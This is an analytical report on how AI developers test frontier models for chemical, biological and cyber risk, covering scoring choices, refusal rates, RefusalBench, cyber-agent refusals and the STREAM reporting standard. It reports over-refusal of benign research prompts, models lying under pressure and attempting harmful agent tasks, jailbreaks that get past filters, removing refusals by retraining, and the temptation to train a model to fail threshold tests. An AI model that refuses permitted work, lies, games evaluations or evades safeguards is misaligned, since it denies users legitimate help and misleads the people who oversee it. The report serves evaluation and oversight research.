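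Google also asked open-ended questions and used multiple-choice benchmarks, which it treats as indirect signals. Outside testers found that the model could save time for people with technical training but was little help to people without it and sometimes hindered them. This result is hard to express in OpenAI's terms, because a model could outscore PhD-level scientists on laboratory questions and still fail to help a beginner who cannot tell which parts of an answer matter.

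Anthropic relied more on direct expert judgement. The *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) describes automated tests and a panel of nine biology experts and two chemistry experts who assessed the model's work. OpenAI also used about a dozen experts, but they took a test themselves to set a score to compare the model against. Expert judgement can pick up bad strategy or poor planning that a quiz would miss. But it is harder to repeat, and with only two chemists, each one's opinion is half the evidence from the chemistry panel.

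The assessment of Opus 4.7 also drew on that of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reported on Mythos nine days earlier, with expert red-teaming, two human uplift trials and automated tests for both CB-1 and CB-2. As Zvi explains in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Anthropic was comfortable with the biological risk from Mythos and judged Opus 4.7 to be weaker. This inference is sounder than the more common one from an older model to a stronger successor, because if the stronger model is not dangerous enough to cross a threshold, a weaker one should not be either. The argument works less well for chemistry, where Opus 4.7 was relatively strong.

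Google's evidence is less reassuring. It published few details of its framework tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so outsiders must rely largely on the details for Gemini 3 Pro. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same alert thresholds as Gemini 3 Pro and no new ones. Google ran its full set of biology and chemistry tests on an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, then did limited extra testing on the final version and found no material change in ability.

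GPT-5.5 has a smaller gap of the same kind. Between 2 and 9 April, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions that differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to repeat its tests on the final version. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, received a version representative of the launch model and another that refused less often. CAISI found no broad increase in abilities relevant to national security compared with a helpful-only version of GPT-5, which was several months old.

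### One virology test, several scores

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test offers a way to compare the models, because several developers already use it and SecureBio chose questions whose answers are difficult to find online. OpenAI and Google both report results on SecureBio's virology questions. But a higher score may not mean that a model knows more virology, because several other details can change a score or the human baseline beside it.

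One difference is the set of questions. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on the test, describes 322 questions. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 350 questions from SecureBio that had been kept out of the model's training, and a few months later gave GPT-6 Astra 322. OpenAI's mark for the test also rose from 22.1% to 31%. A reader comparing the two OpenAI reports would need to account for both changes, even though the developer and the source of the questions are the same.

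Google shuffled the answer choices, asked each question several times and reported the overall share of correct responses. Shuffling prevents a model from benefiting if it tends to favour, say, the first option. The number of repetitions varied between models and benchmarks because of practical limits. This affects how precise the scores are more than how high they are, so two models a few points apart may not really differ.

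Refusals can cause much larger distortions. SecureBio compared a pre-release model with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 on two related tests, one of human pathology and one of molecular biology. The older models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored higher than the new model on those they answered. They may have known more, or they may have refused the hardest questions, leaving themselves an easier test. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer would produce a different ranking, and so would OpenAI's cautious practice of counting refusals as correct.

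Human scores have a similar problem. SecureBio's experts often answer only some of the questions, whereas the model answers all of them. If the experts receive questions in their own specialities, the baseline is higher than it would be if they answered every question.

Access to tools can also affect results. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a computer and a browser for the protein test but not for every question-and-answer test. A model that can search the web or enlarge part of an image might do better on a virology question without knowing any more virology. Testing both with and without tools is worthwhile, since the two conditions measure different things and many real users have a browser.

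### What repeated attempts do to a score

The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. If testers report the average success rate, the model scores 20%. If they let it try 12 times and count any success, it fails only when all 12 attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.8 to the 12th power, or about 7%, so the model scores 93%.

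Testers call the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts "pass@12". The difference is not hypothetical, because the cyber tests in the GPT-5.5 report use several such rules:

| Test of GPT-5.5 | How testers counted success | Score of a model with a 20% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, flaws in web software | Average of 3 attempts | 20% |
| UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks | Any success in 5 attempts | 67% |
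| OpenAI's professional hacking puzzles | Any success in 12 attempts, from 16 runs | 93% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | Any success in 16 attempts | 97% |

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller than in the example. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of its expert-level tasks with one attempt and 90.5% with five. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the score with five attempts would have been above 99%. The model evidently failed some tasks almost every time. The number of attempts also affected GPT-5.5's rank among the models the institute had tested, which was first with five attempts and second with one.

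The choice of measure can also change how fast progress appears. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.5 on 11 long hacking scenarios. The model solved seven at least once, against five for GPT-5.4, which looks like steady improvement. The average success rate nearly tripled, from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 26% for GPT-5.5.

Both ways of counting are reasonable. OpenAI averages its CVE-Bench results because an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect. Counting any success makes sense for an attacker who can try repeatedly in private and easily see when an attack has worked. Those conditions are less common in biology. A novice who receives twelve different suggestions for fixing an experiment may have no way to tell which is right except by trying them in the laboratory, which takes days or weeks for each one. So for troubleshooting questions, the success rate of a single attempt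 probably better reflects the help a novice would get.

OpenAI's protein test shows how much such a rule can affect results. Each problem had five candidates, only one of which worked, and OpenAI counted a success if the model was right in any of four attempts. The model was not told how many candidates worked. With that information, a model could pick one at random and be right 20% of the time, which over four independent attempts would give a success rate of 59%. That is above OpenAI's 50% level of concern and requires no knowledge of proteins. Some later versions worked out the number from a variable name, which made this kind of guessing possible.

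### Attempts at common ground

In METR's comparison of twelve safety frameworks, all but Cohere's mention biological weapons or a broader category that includes them. All twelve describe protections for released models, and eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the files someone would have to steal to run it. Only seven commit the developer to trying to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, although a low score means little without that effort.

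METR put the companies' wording side by side but did not try to convert one company's thresholds into another's. Conversion would be difficult because the definitions combine the attacker's skill and resources, the novelty of the weapon and the amount of harm in different ways. The comparison dates from December 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its quoted thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum approached the problem with a taxonomy that sorts tests by method (benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials) and separately by purpose. The taxonomy also recommends basing a test of maximum ability on a specific threat, such as someone misusing a model online or stealing its weights without the computing power to retrain it much. Two developers that followed this advice could at least tell whether their tests were meant to measure the same thing. They could still choose different questions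 and pass marks, because the taxonomy prescribes neither.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models, and each relaxed some filters external to its models so the other's tests could run. Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation, sabotage and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI checked whether the Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority and resisted jailbreaks, and whether they invented facts or schemed against users.

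Anthropic and OpenAI each found problems in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated requests for help with bioweapons, drugs and terrorist attacks, but that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude followed its instructions well but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes, so which models did better depends on how one weighs refusals against errors.

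The exercise was an advance because the same tester applied the same tests to models from two companies, but it did not produce a common standard for biological risk. The tests measured how models behave, not whether they could provide expert help with a weapon, and neither company aimed for an exact comparison. Each company also knew its own models better, which can affect the results even when both try to be fair.

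### The case against settling on common tests now

The Future of Life Institute wants companies to replace qualitative thresholds with measurable ones. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, according to policy text quoted by METR, because they offer flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. There are good reasons to hesitate before standardizing tests across the industry.

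Tests quickly become too easy to be informative. OpenAI used to report results on hacking puzzles at high school, college and professional level, but it has dropped the two easier sets, and GPT-5.5 has saturated the professional one. Google has retired all but one of its cyber benchmarks because the others added little information. Every OpenAI model in the GPT-5.5 comparison beats the median virologist. If the industry had agreed in 2024 to use the median virologist as a common threshold, companies would now be testing for something nearly all leading models can do, and negotiating a replacement might take longer than a generation of models lasts.

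Developers also have legitimate reasons to study different threats. A test of whether a beginner can reproduce a known virus may reveal nothing about whether a well-funded team can design a new one. A company that plans to publish its model's weights has to consider attackers who can remove the safeguards through further training, while one that offers the model only through its own app has to worry more about jailbreaks.

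A developer whose model must score below a fixed threshold could be tempted to train it to fail those particular questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Even without cheating, a fixed test can lose its value because published questions and answers can end up in training data and make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI therefore keeps its tacit-knowledge questions unpublished, which protects the test but prevents other developers and outsiders from using it.

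These objections apply more strongly to a single pass mark than to a small shared set of questions that every developer runs alongside its own tests. An outside body could keep the questions secret and replace some every year, which would reduce both saturation and training to the test. Developers would also need to agree to test the released version of the model, report the average score of single attempts, and list refusals separately. The results would show whether one company's "not reached" and another's "High" described similar models, though they would not determine whether a model was safe to release.

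None of this would require a shared theory of biological risk. SecureBio already runs the same tests on models from several companies, so part of what is needed is in place. The main obstacle is that its results are hard to compare when a model refuses most of the questions. Only the developers can solve that, by supplying versions that refuse less.

### Later reports

OpenAI's High label now does little to distinguish its later models from one another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry, from the flagship Sol to Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI gave the same classification to a version of GPT-5.5 specialised in biology, described in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card, even though that model outperforms the ordinary GPT-5.5 on useful biological work. GPT-6 Astra is also High. How close each model comes to Critical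 is more informative, and OpenAI built new tests for that level before it released Astra.

Anthropic's CB-1 category also covers models of very different capability. The company released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the chemical and biological protections it had used for Opus 5, and treats Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model. In June 2026 it placed the much more capable Mythos 5 in the same category. Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also believed that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

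Google DeepMind changed its framework again on 17 April 2026, after releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro. It added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields, alongside its existing critical levels. Comparisons between Gemini 3.1 Pro and later models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, therefore have to account for this change. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this was the first version the company published without a press release.

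As models approach the upper thresholds, the decisions depend more on small groups of people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published in September 2026, found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on the model's failure to show good strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical advice when people tested it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of those evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

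## Capability evidence and refusal evidence at xAI, Meta and Chinese developers

Developers defend releasing a powerful model with one or both of two arguments. The *capability argument* is that the model cannot give serious help with dangerous tasks such as making a biological weapon. The *refusal argument* is that refusals, filters and limits on access will stop people from getting that help. Much of the evidence from xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers is about refusals, and a high refusal rate can mean several things.

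### What each argument has to prove

To make the capability argument, testers have to try hard to get the model to succeed and show that it still fails. They need a version that does not refuse, the tools an attacker would have, and a threshold that corresponds to real danger. If they don't try hard enough, a capable model can look harmless. The conclusion can also go out of date after release, when users connect the model to better software. While it holds, it covers every route to misuse, including theft, because a model that cannot help with a pathogen cannot help someone who steals it to make one.

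The refusal argument assumes that the model could do harm, so the developer has to test the product people will use, against attackers about as skilled and patient as real ones, and report how often harmful answers get through. Even a low rate can be too high if attackers persist. If safeguards fail on 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45.

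Real attempts are not independent, because a filter may consistently block some requests and miss others. The developer may also close an attacker's account long before the 45th attempt, and a single harmful answer is far from enough to build a weapon. But a refusal rate is much less informative if the developer discloses nothing about persistent attackers or how it monitors them.

How much a refusal rate matters also depends on what the model can do. A 99% rate is very important if the model could help build a weapon, but hardly matters otherwise.

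### xAI's reports on Grok

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has three parts. "Abuse potential" contains the refusal evidence and "dual-use capabilities" contains the capability evidence. "Concerning propensities" covers lying and flattery, which matter for other reasons.

In the refusal tests, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful chat requests. xAI also tested a separate filter that screens incoming requests for restricted biology and chemistry. When people asked directly, the filter missed 3% of the biology requests and none of the chemistry requests. When the requests included an attack on the filter, it missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry requests. xAI disclosed that the refusal figures in its earlier model cards were wrong because it had tested only the English prompts in a set that covers six languages.

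xAI removed the safeguards for its capability tests. Grok 4.1 scored 61% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts scored 22%. It matched the human score on troubleshooting laboratory protocols but scored well below it on reading scientific figures. xAI said it had introduced filters for biology and chemistry in response to these results, so it was making the refusal argument in those fields. It made the capability argument for hacking and persuasion, where Grok 4.1 performed well below human security experts and won none of its games in a test of manipulating another model.

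xAI did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk tier. Readers learn that the model beat virologists by a wide margin, but not whether xAI considers that dangerous or what score would have changed its plans.

In the part on propensities, xAI wrote that honesty training reduces how often the model lies, but Grok 4.1 lied in 49% of cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, compared with 43% for Grok 4. Grok 4.1 might have lied even more without the training, but xAI published no comparison with a version that lacked it.

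#### The one-in-twenty criterion

Grok 4.1's report refers to xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August. Six weeks after releasing the model, xAI issued a new policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), with two numerical criteria for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about biology and chemistry and be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK. The honesty criterion is loose enough that Grok 4.1 would have narrowly met it.

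The 1-in-20 criterion concerns only refusals, so a model could know far more about pathogens than its predecessor and still meet it. xAI does not specify whether the limit applies to plain requests or also to requests from people trying to get around the safeguards. The difference matters, because Grok 4.1's biology filter missed 3% of the former and 20% of the latter. (Those figures describe the filter alone. The model might have refused some of the requests that got past it.)

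For other dangers, xAI relies on the capability argument. It cites outside assessments in which its models performed below the level of a human professional at realistic hacking, so it uses only its basic refusal policy against cyberattacks. On nuclear weapons, it is reasonably confident that its models have not learned secret information, and it points to tight controls on nuclear material.

The Future of Life Institute objects that xAI's thresholds are "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release. The company's record offers some support for this. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI violated its August 2025 policy almost immediately by releasing its Grok Code Fast 1 model.

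#### Newer Grok models

| | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 7% | 0% | 0.93% |
| Harmful agent tasks attempted (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% | Not reported |
| Virology Capabilities Test, without safeguards | 61% | 54% | 67.4% |
| Dishonesty on MASK | 49% | 27% | 1.9%, with corrected marking |
| Risk tier | None | None | None, but "below" xAI's thresholds |

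Small differences between these columns mean little, because xAI changed several of the tests. For example, Grok 4 scored 60% on the virology test in one report and 55% in the next, so the drop from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20 may not be a real loss of ability.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has new headings, malicious use and loss of control, with the dual-use tests in a part of their own. The model refused almost everything in chat but went along with 30% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, which asks a model to commit fraud, harassment or cybercrime using tools. That was twice the rate for Grok 4.1. xAI commented only that the model "refuses most requests", as it had for Grok 4.1. It also stopped giving error rates for the biology and chemistry filter.

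Part of the text seems to have been copied unchanged from the earlier report. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on questions about cloning genes, but in xAI's own table the model scored 67% and the humans 60%, so the text understates the model's ability.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) separates the two kinds of evidence more clearly, with capability tests run without safeguards and refusal tests run with them. xAI also reported for the first time that a model was below its framework's thresholds for dual-use biological knowledge. It did not give the thresholds in the report, so a reader cannot tell how close 67.4% on the virology test came. The company had meanwhile revised its policy again. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) draws on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

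### Meta and the other three on the same scale

Meta openly relied on refusals in its risk assessment of Muse Spark. After testing both a helpful-only version and the product, it rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high without mitigations and moderate or lower with them. The difference is the reduction in risk that Meta expects from its safeguards, and if they fail, the high rating applies. xAI had run the same two kinds of test on Grok 4.1 but did not use either to assign a risk rating.

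The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed account of how it identifies threats. But Meta's risk ratings lack measurable thresholds, so it is hard to check how well safeguards would have to work to lower a risk from high to moderate.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combine the arguments in different ways for biological and chemical weapons:

| Developer and model | What the developer argues the model cannot do | What it relies on safeguards to prevent |
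|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Reach the Critical threshold | Help for novices with known threats |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Give the help with new weapons that CB-2 describes | Help with existing weapons |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Add severe harm, as described in Uplift Level 1 | Nothing in its formal verdict |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Nothing in its final verdict | Harm from a model that is probably high-risk |
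| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Nothing in this field | Answers to restricted requests |

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on refusals to address the lesser danger and on the model's lack of ability to address the greater one. This is sensible as long as the model is below the upper threshold, because a safeguard failure then has limited consequences. Google DeepMind relies most on the argument that its models lack the ability, although it also applies safeguards before a model reaches the company's critical levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends risk tiers to harmful manipulation, which the company's Preparedness Framework does not track.

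### What a refusal rate leaves out

Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Model A refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, while Model B refuses 50 of each. Both have an overall refusal rate of 50%, although Model A makes no mistakes and Model B does no better than chance at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A measure called Youden's J distinguishes them. It is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. Model A scores 1 − 0 = 1, and Model B scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

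*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) applied this measure to 18 leading models and, for comparison, an older open model. It uses 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the protein involved. One task, for example, asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a target, which is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. Every model received all 141 prompts five times, with the same short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. Three AI models classified most of the answers. Because one of the three came from Nvidia, a separate pair classified the answers from the Nvidia model being tested.

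In a separate set of 15 prompts, the researchers asked for plainly harmful help with no research or medical purpose. They expected a well-behaved model to refuse at least 95% of the time.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All 141 prompts refused | Dual-use minus benign, in points | Plainly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 3.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 23.4 | 100% |
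| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 66.7 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 29.8 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 78.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 13.2 | 96.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 8.5 | 73.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.5 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused more prompts than any other model and barely distinguished between human proteins and toxins. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by refusal rate but was the best at telling the risk levels apart. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so nearly all the additional refusals in Opus 4.7 were of harmless requests.

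Youden's J has its own weakness here, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. Those prompts are set in legitimate research, and a molecule that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores badly because it answered most of the dual-use prompts, but it refused 96% of the plainly harmful ones. If only the plainly harmful prompts are counted as harmful, Gemini's J rises from 13 points to 92, close to Grok's 97. Those 15 prompts are too few to settle the ranking, but they show that it depends on what counts as harmful.

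The refusal rates roughly match the companies' arguments. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI rely on safeguards against misuse in biology, and their larger models refused most of the dual-use prompts. Google argues that its model falls short of the dangerous level, and Gemini refused few. One possible explanation is that a company that relies on refusals has more reason to accept some unnecessary ones.

A developer's refusal evidence for its main model may not apply to its smaller ones. GPT-5.5 refused all the plainly harmful prompts, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused 10.7%. Refusal rates can also depend on how a model's general instructions are worded. When Weidener and colleagues varied these instructions for five models, the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

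The researchers all work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and are interested in models that can run biological research without stopping. That may explain their emphasis on needless refusals, though they published their main prompts and code for others to check. They define a refusal slightly differently across the paper, so differences of a point or less are not worth interpreting. The count also misses some refusals that look like answers to the question "should I help?" Half of the 18 leading models often gave partial help with dual-use requests while adding warnings or leaving things out, which a yes-or-no measure cannot capture.

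#### One hundred per cent and 59 per cent

Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the dangerous requests in xAI's own biology and chemistry sets. It refused 59.2% in a test by LatchBio, which runs biology benchmarks for AI models. That test combines routine tasks from published work with 46 tasks that resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard. The two results are compatible, because an open request for a weapon is much easier to recognise than a disguised one. A reader who saw only the model card would overestimate the safeguards.

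Grok 4.6 still did better than its competitors. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that it completed 64.8% of the routine tasks and was the only model tested to exceed 50% on both measures. LatchBio had found significantly weaker results with earlier versions of Grok 4.6, so the figures describe the model xAI was serving around the start of September, not necessarily the one it released in August.

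xAI considers needless refusals as serious a risk as helping with misuse, since they could slow down the people who detect outbreaks. Youden's J gives the two errors equal weight as well. That seems reasonable for a request with modest consequences either way. It is harder to defend for the most dangerous requests, where one harmful answer could cost far more than many unnecessary refusals.

### Refusals by cyber agents

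Judging refusals is even harder in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. A request to find weaknesses in a hospital's website might come from a criminal or from the hospital's own security staff.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting requests by target. Under its proposal, an AI agent should always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, and should always help with practice targets. For all other targets, the decision depends on context, and the paper acknowledges that most security work falls into this last group.

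They then gave eight models from US companies 20 tasks, each involving a flaw in a web page connected with one of the four protected fields. Each model tried every task five times. In a setting built on real websites, six of the eight refused at most 5% of the time, including three that never refused: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time and GPT-5.1 Codex 21%.

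These models do refuse some cyber requests, despite the low rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both GPT models refused every task in another setting, where the targets were harmless demonstration pages. Sonnet refused none of the realistic tasks, so its behavior was the reverse of what a user or a regulator would want. Jones and colleagues attribute such results to models reacting to superficial features of a request instead of investigating the target. Agents looked into their surroundings and then refused in only 18 of 800 realistic trials.

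The researchers ran all eight models in OpenAI's Codex agent software, so Claude or Gemini might behave differently in their makers' own products, which can have additional filters. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight. It is debatable whether an agent should always refuse work on hospitals and power grids, which need security testing more than most. An agent cannot reliably verify that a user has permission, and stricter refusals would not change that.

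The study and Grok 4.20's results on AgentHarm together give good reason to distrust chat tests as evidence of how models behave as agents. Grok 4.20 answered almost no harmful chat requests but attempted nearly a third of the harmful agent tasks. Developers increasingly sell their models as agents, so they need to report refusal rates for agent use separately.

### Why Chinese developers' evidence leans towards refusal

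Chinese regulation gives developers a reason to concentrate on refusals. The binding rules and the standard GB/T 45654-2025 cover the content an AI service produces and the questions it should decline. They do not address severe risks from frontier capabilities or require developers to find out what a model could help an attacker do.

The Future of Life Institute's grades fit this explanation. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received an F for Risk Assessment but a C- for current harms, the part of the index that includes safety benchmarks. Meta received a D- for current harms and xAI an F. The institute attributes the two Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulatory environment rather than to their own leadership on safety. It calls relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. This criticism is harsh on companies that are following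 the law, but it has merit because a company can comply fully without learning how dangerous its model is.

Attention to content also does not guarantee refusals in biology. On the plainly harmful prompts in RefusalBench, Chinese models ranged from almost complete refusal to almost none:

| Developer and model | Plainly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | 100% |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 73.3% |
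| MiniMax, M2.7 | 72.0% |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3 Next | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek, V3.2 | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues cite earlier work by Pan and Xu, who found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models do. A developer can evidently train a model to refuse political questions but still answer dangerous questions about pathogens. Weidener and colleagues found no overall difference between US and Asian models in how often they refused harmless biology prompts, but they tested so few models that they could have missed a moderate difference. Low refusal rates are not specific to China, since Mistral Large 3 did no better than DeepSeek V3.2.

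### When anyone can download the model

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have all published the weights of some of their models, as have Mistral and Nvidia. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Super refused 89.3% of the plainly harmful prompts in RefusalBench. That figure is for the unmodified model, accessed through an online service. People who download the weights can run the model without the service's filters and can retrain it, which may weaken or remove the refusals it learned.

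The source of a model's refusals therefore matters if its weights are released. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, whereas most refusals by the other models it analysed came from separate moderation systems. Those systems would not be included with released weights. A model that refuses by itself would still do so at first, but anyone running it would be free to remove its refusals.

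A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the measures that strengthen the refusal argument for an online product. It cannot suspend an account that keeps sending dangerous requests or fix a newly discovered weakness in copies people already have. Meta's argument that safeguards reduce Muse Spark's risk from high to moderate or lower would not work if the model's weights were freely available.

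Refusal rates still have some value for open-weight models. Many people use these models unmodified, often through online services, and a model that refuses is less likely to help someone acting on impulse. But refusal rates provide little evidence of what a determined attacker could do by retraining the model or paying someone else to retrain it. To assess that threat, the developer needs capability evidence before release, from a helpful-only version and preferably also from a version that testers have retrained to be as dangerous as they can make it.

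## How fully developers describe their tests

A score in a model report means little unless the developer explains how it ran the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for that explanation, with 28 items that a model report should cover when it presents results from a chemical or biological benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks). The team built on an earlier checklist by one of its members and revised the standard after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM does not yet cover red-teaming or human uplift trials.

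For each item, a model report earns half a point if it gives a stated minimum of detail, a full point if it also gives most of the further detail, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human expert scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. This rule is strict, but it saves readers from assembling the evidence from several documents.

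### What STREAM asks for

The first three items link a test to a danger. The first requires the developer to name the ability being measured and the kind of attacker it is concerned about, because a test of laboratory troubleshooting is more relevant to a novice following a known recipe than to an expert designing a new pathogen. The second requires it to state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before seeing the results. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues set the threshold at 60%, the level of a science undergraduate. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, because the multiple-choice questions are easier than the real work, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has them. The third item is a sample question with an answer.

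Nine items concern how the developer built and marked the test. Readers need to know the number of questions, the format and who wrote the answer key, since a key can contain mistakes or fail to allow for a correct answer in different units. If people marked the written answers, the developer should describe their qualifications and how often they agreed. If a model marked them, the developer should name it and explain whether anyone checked its marks against human ones, because models tend to favour answers from models in their own family.

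A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Three items on elicitation help readers tell the difference: the exact version tested, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. Removing safeguards does not always raise a score, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models with and without them. In two tests of an older OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher.

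Three more items cover the result: suitable summary figures such as the average or best score, a margin of error with the number of runs, and any results under other conditions. The margin matters because many of these tests are short. If a model scores a proportion *p* on *n* questions, a rough 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36% on the 108 questions of ProtocolQA, so the margin is about 9 points either way. The top of that range, about 51%, is below the experts' score of 54%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the model scored 45.37% and the range reached 55%, so it might have matched the experts. Both calculations treat the experts' score as exact, although it also has a margin of error.

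STREAM also requires a margin of error for the human scores. The developer should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, and what time, tools and incentives it gave them. Experts who are rushed or poorly motivated score lower, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without human scores has to explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing a model only with other models is risky, because if each generation is only slightly better than the last, readers may not notice how capable models have become.

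The last five items cover the developer's conclusions: the verdict and the evidence behind it, the results that would have changed it, how performance might improve in the coming months, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether staff disagreed about them. A reader who learns that staff had only two days, for instance, may put less weight on the verdict.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

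Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three appeared between April and June 2025, before McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, and some other companies had published too little to compare.

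Two researchers independently scored most of the tests and wrote down their reasons. All three team members then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in a few cases. Only one person did the first scoring of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The team sent its judgements to each company's safety staff for comment and considered any objections before settling the scores. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they knew what each item meant, but they were not independent judges of whether its items were the right ones.

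Some of STREAM's items are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for model graders, so at most 23 normally apply to a single test.

| Model report | Test | Items met fully or partly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, open questions | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-described test, from LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 | 48% |
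| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-described tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The developers often left out different things. For the Virology Capabilities Test, only Google gave labelled margins of error, but it left out human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 items were met fully or partly by at least one developer, and eight of those were met fully. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every item would therefore have done much better than any of the three.

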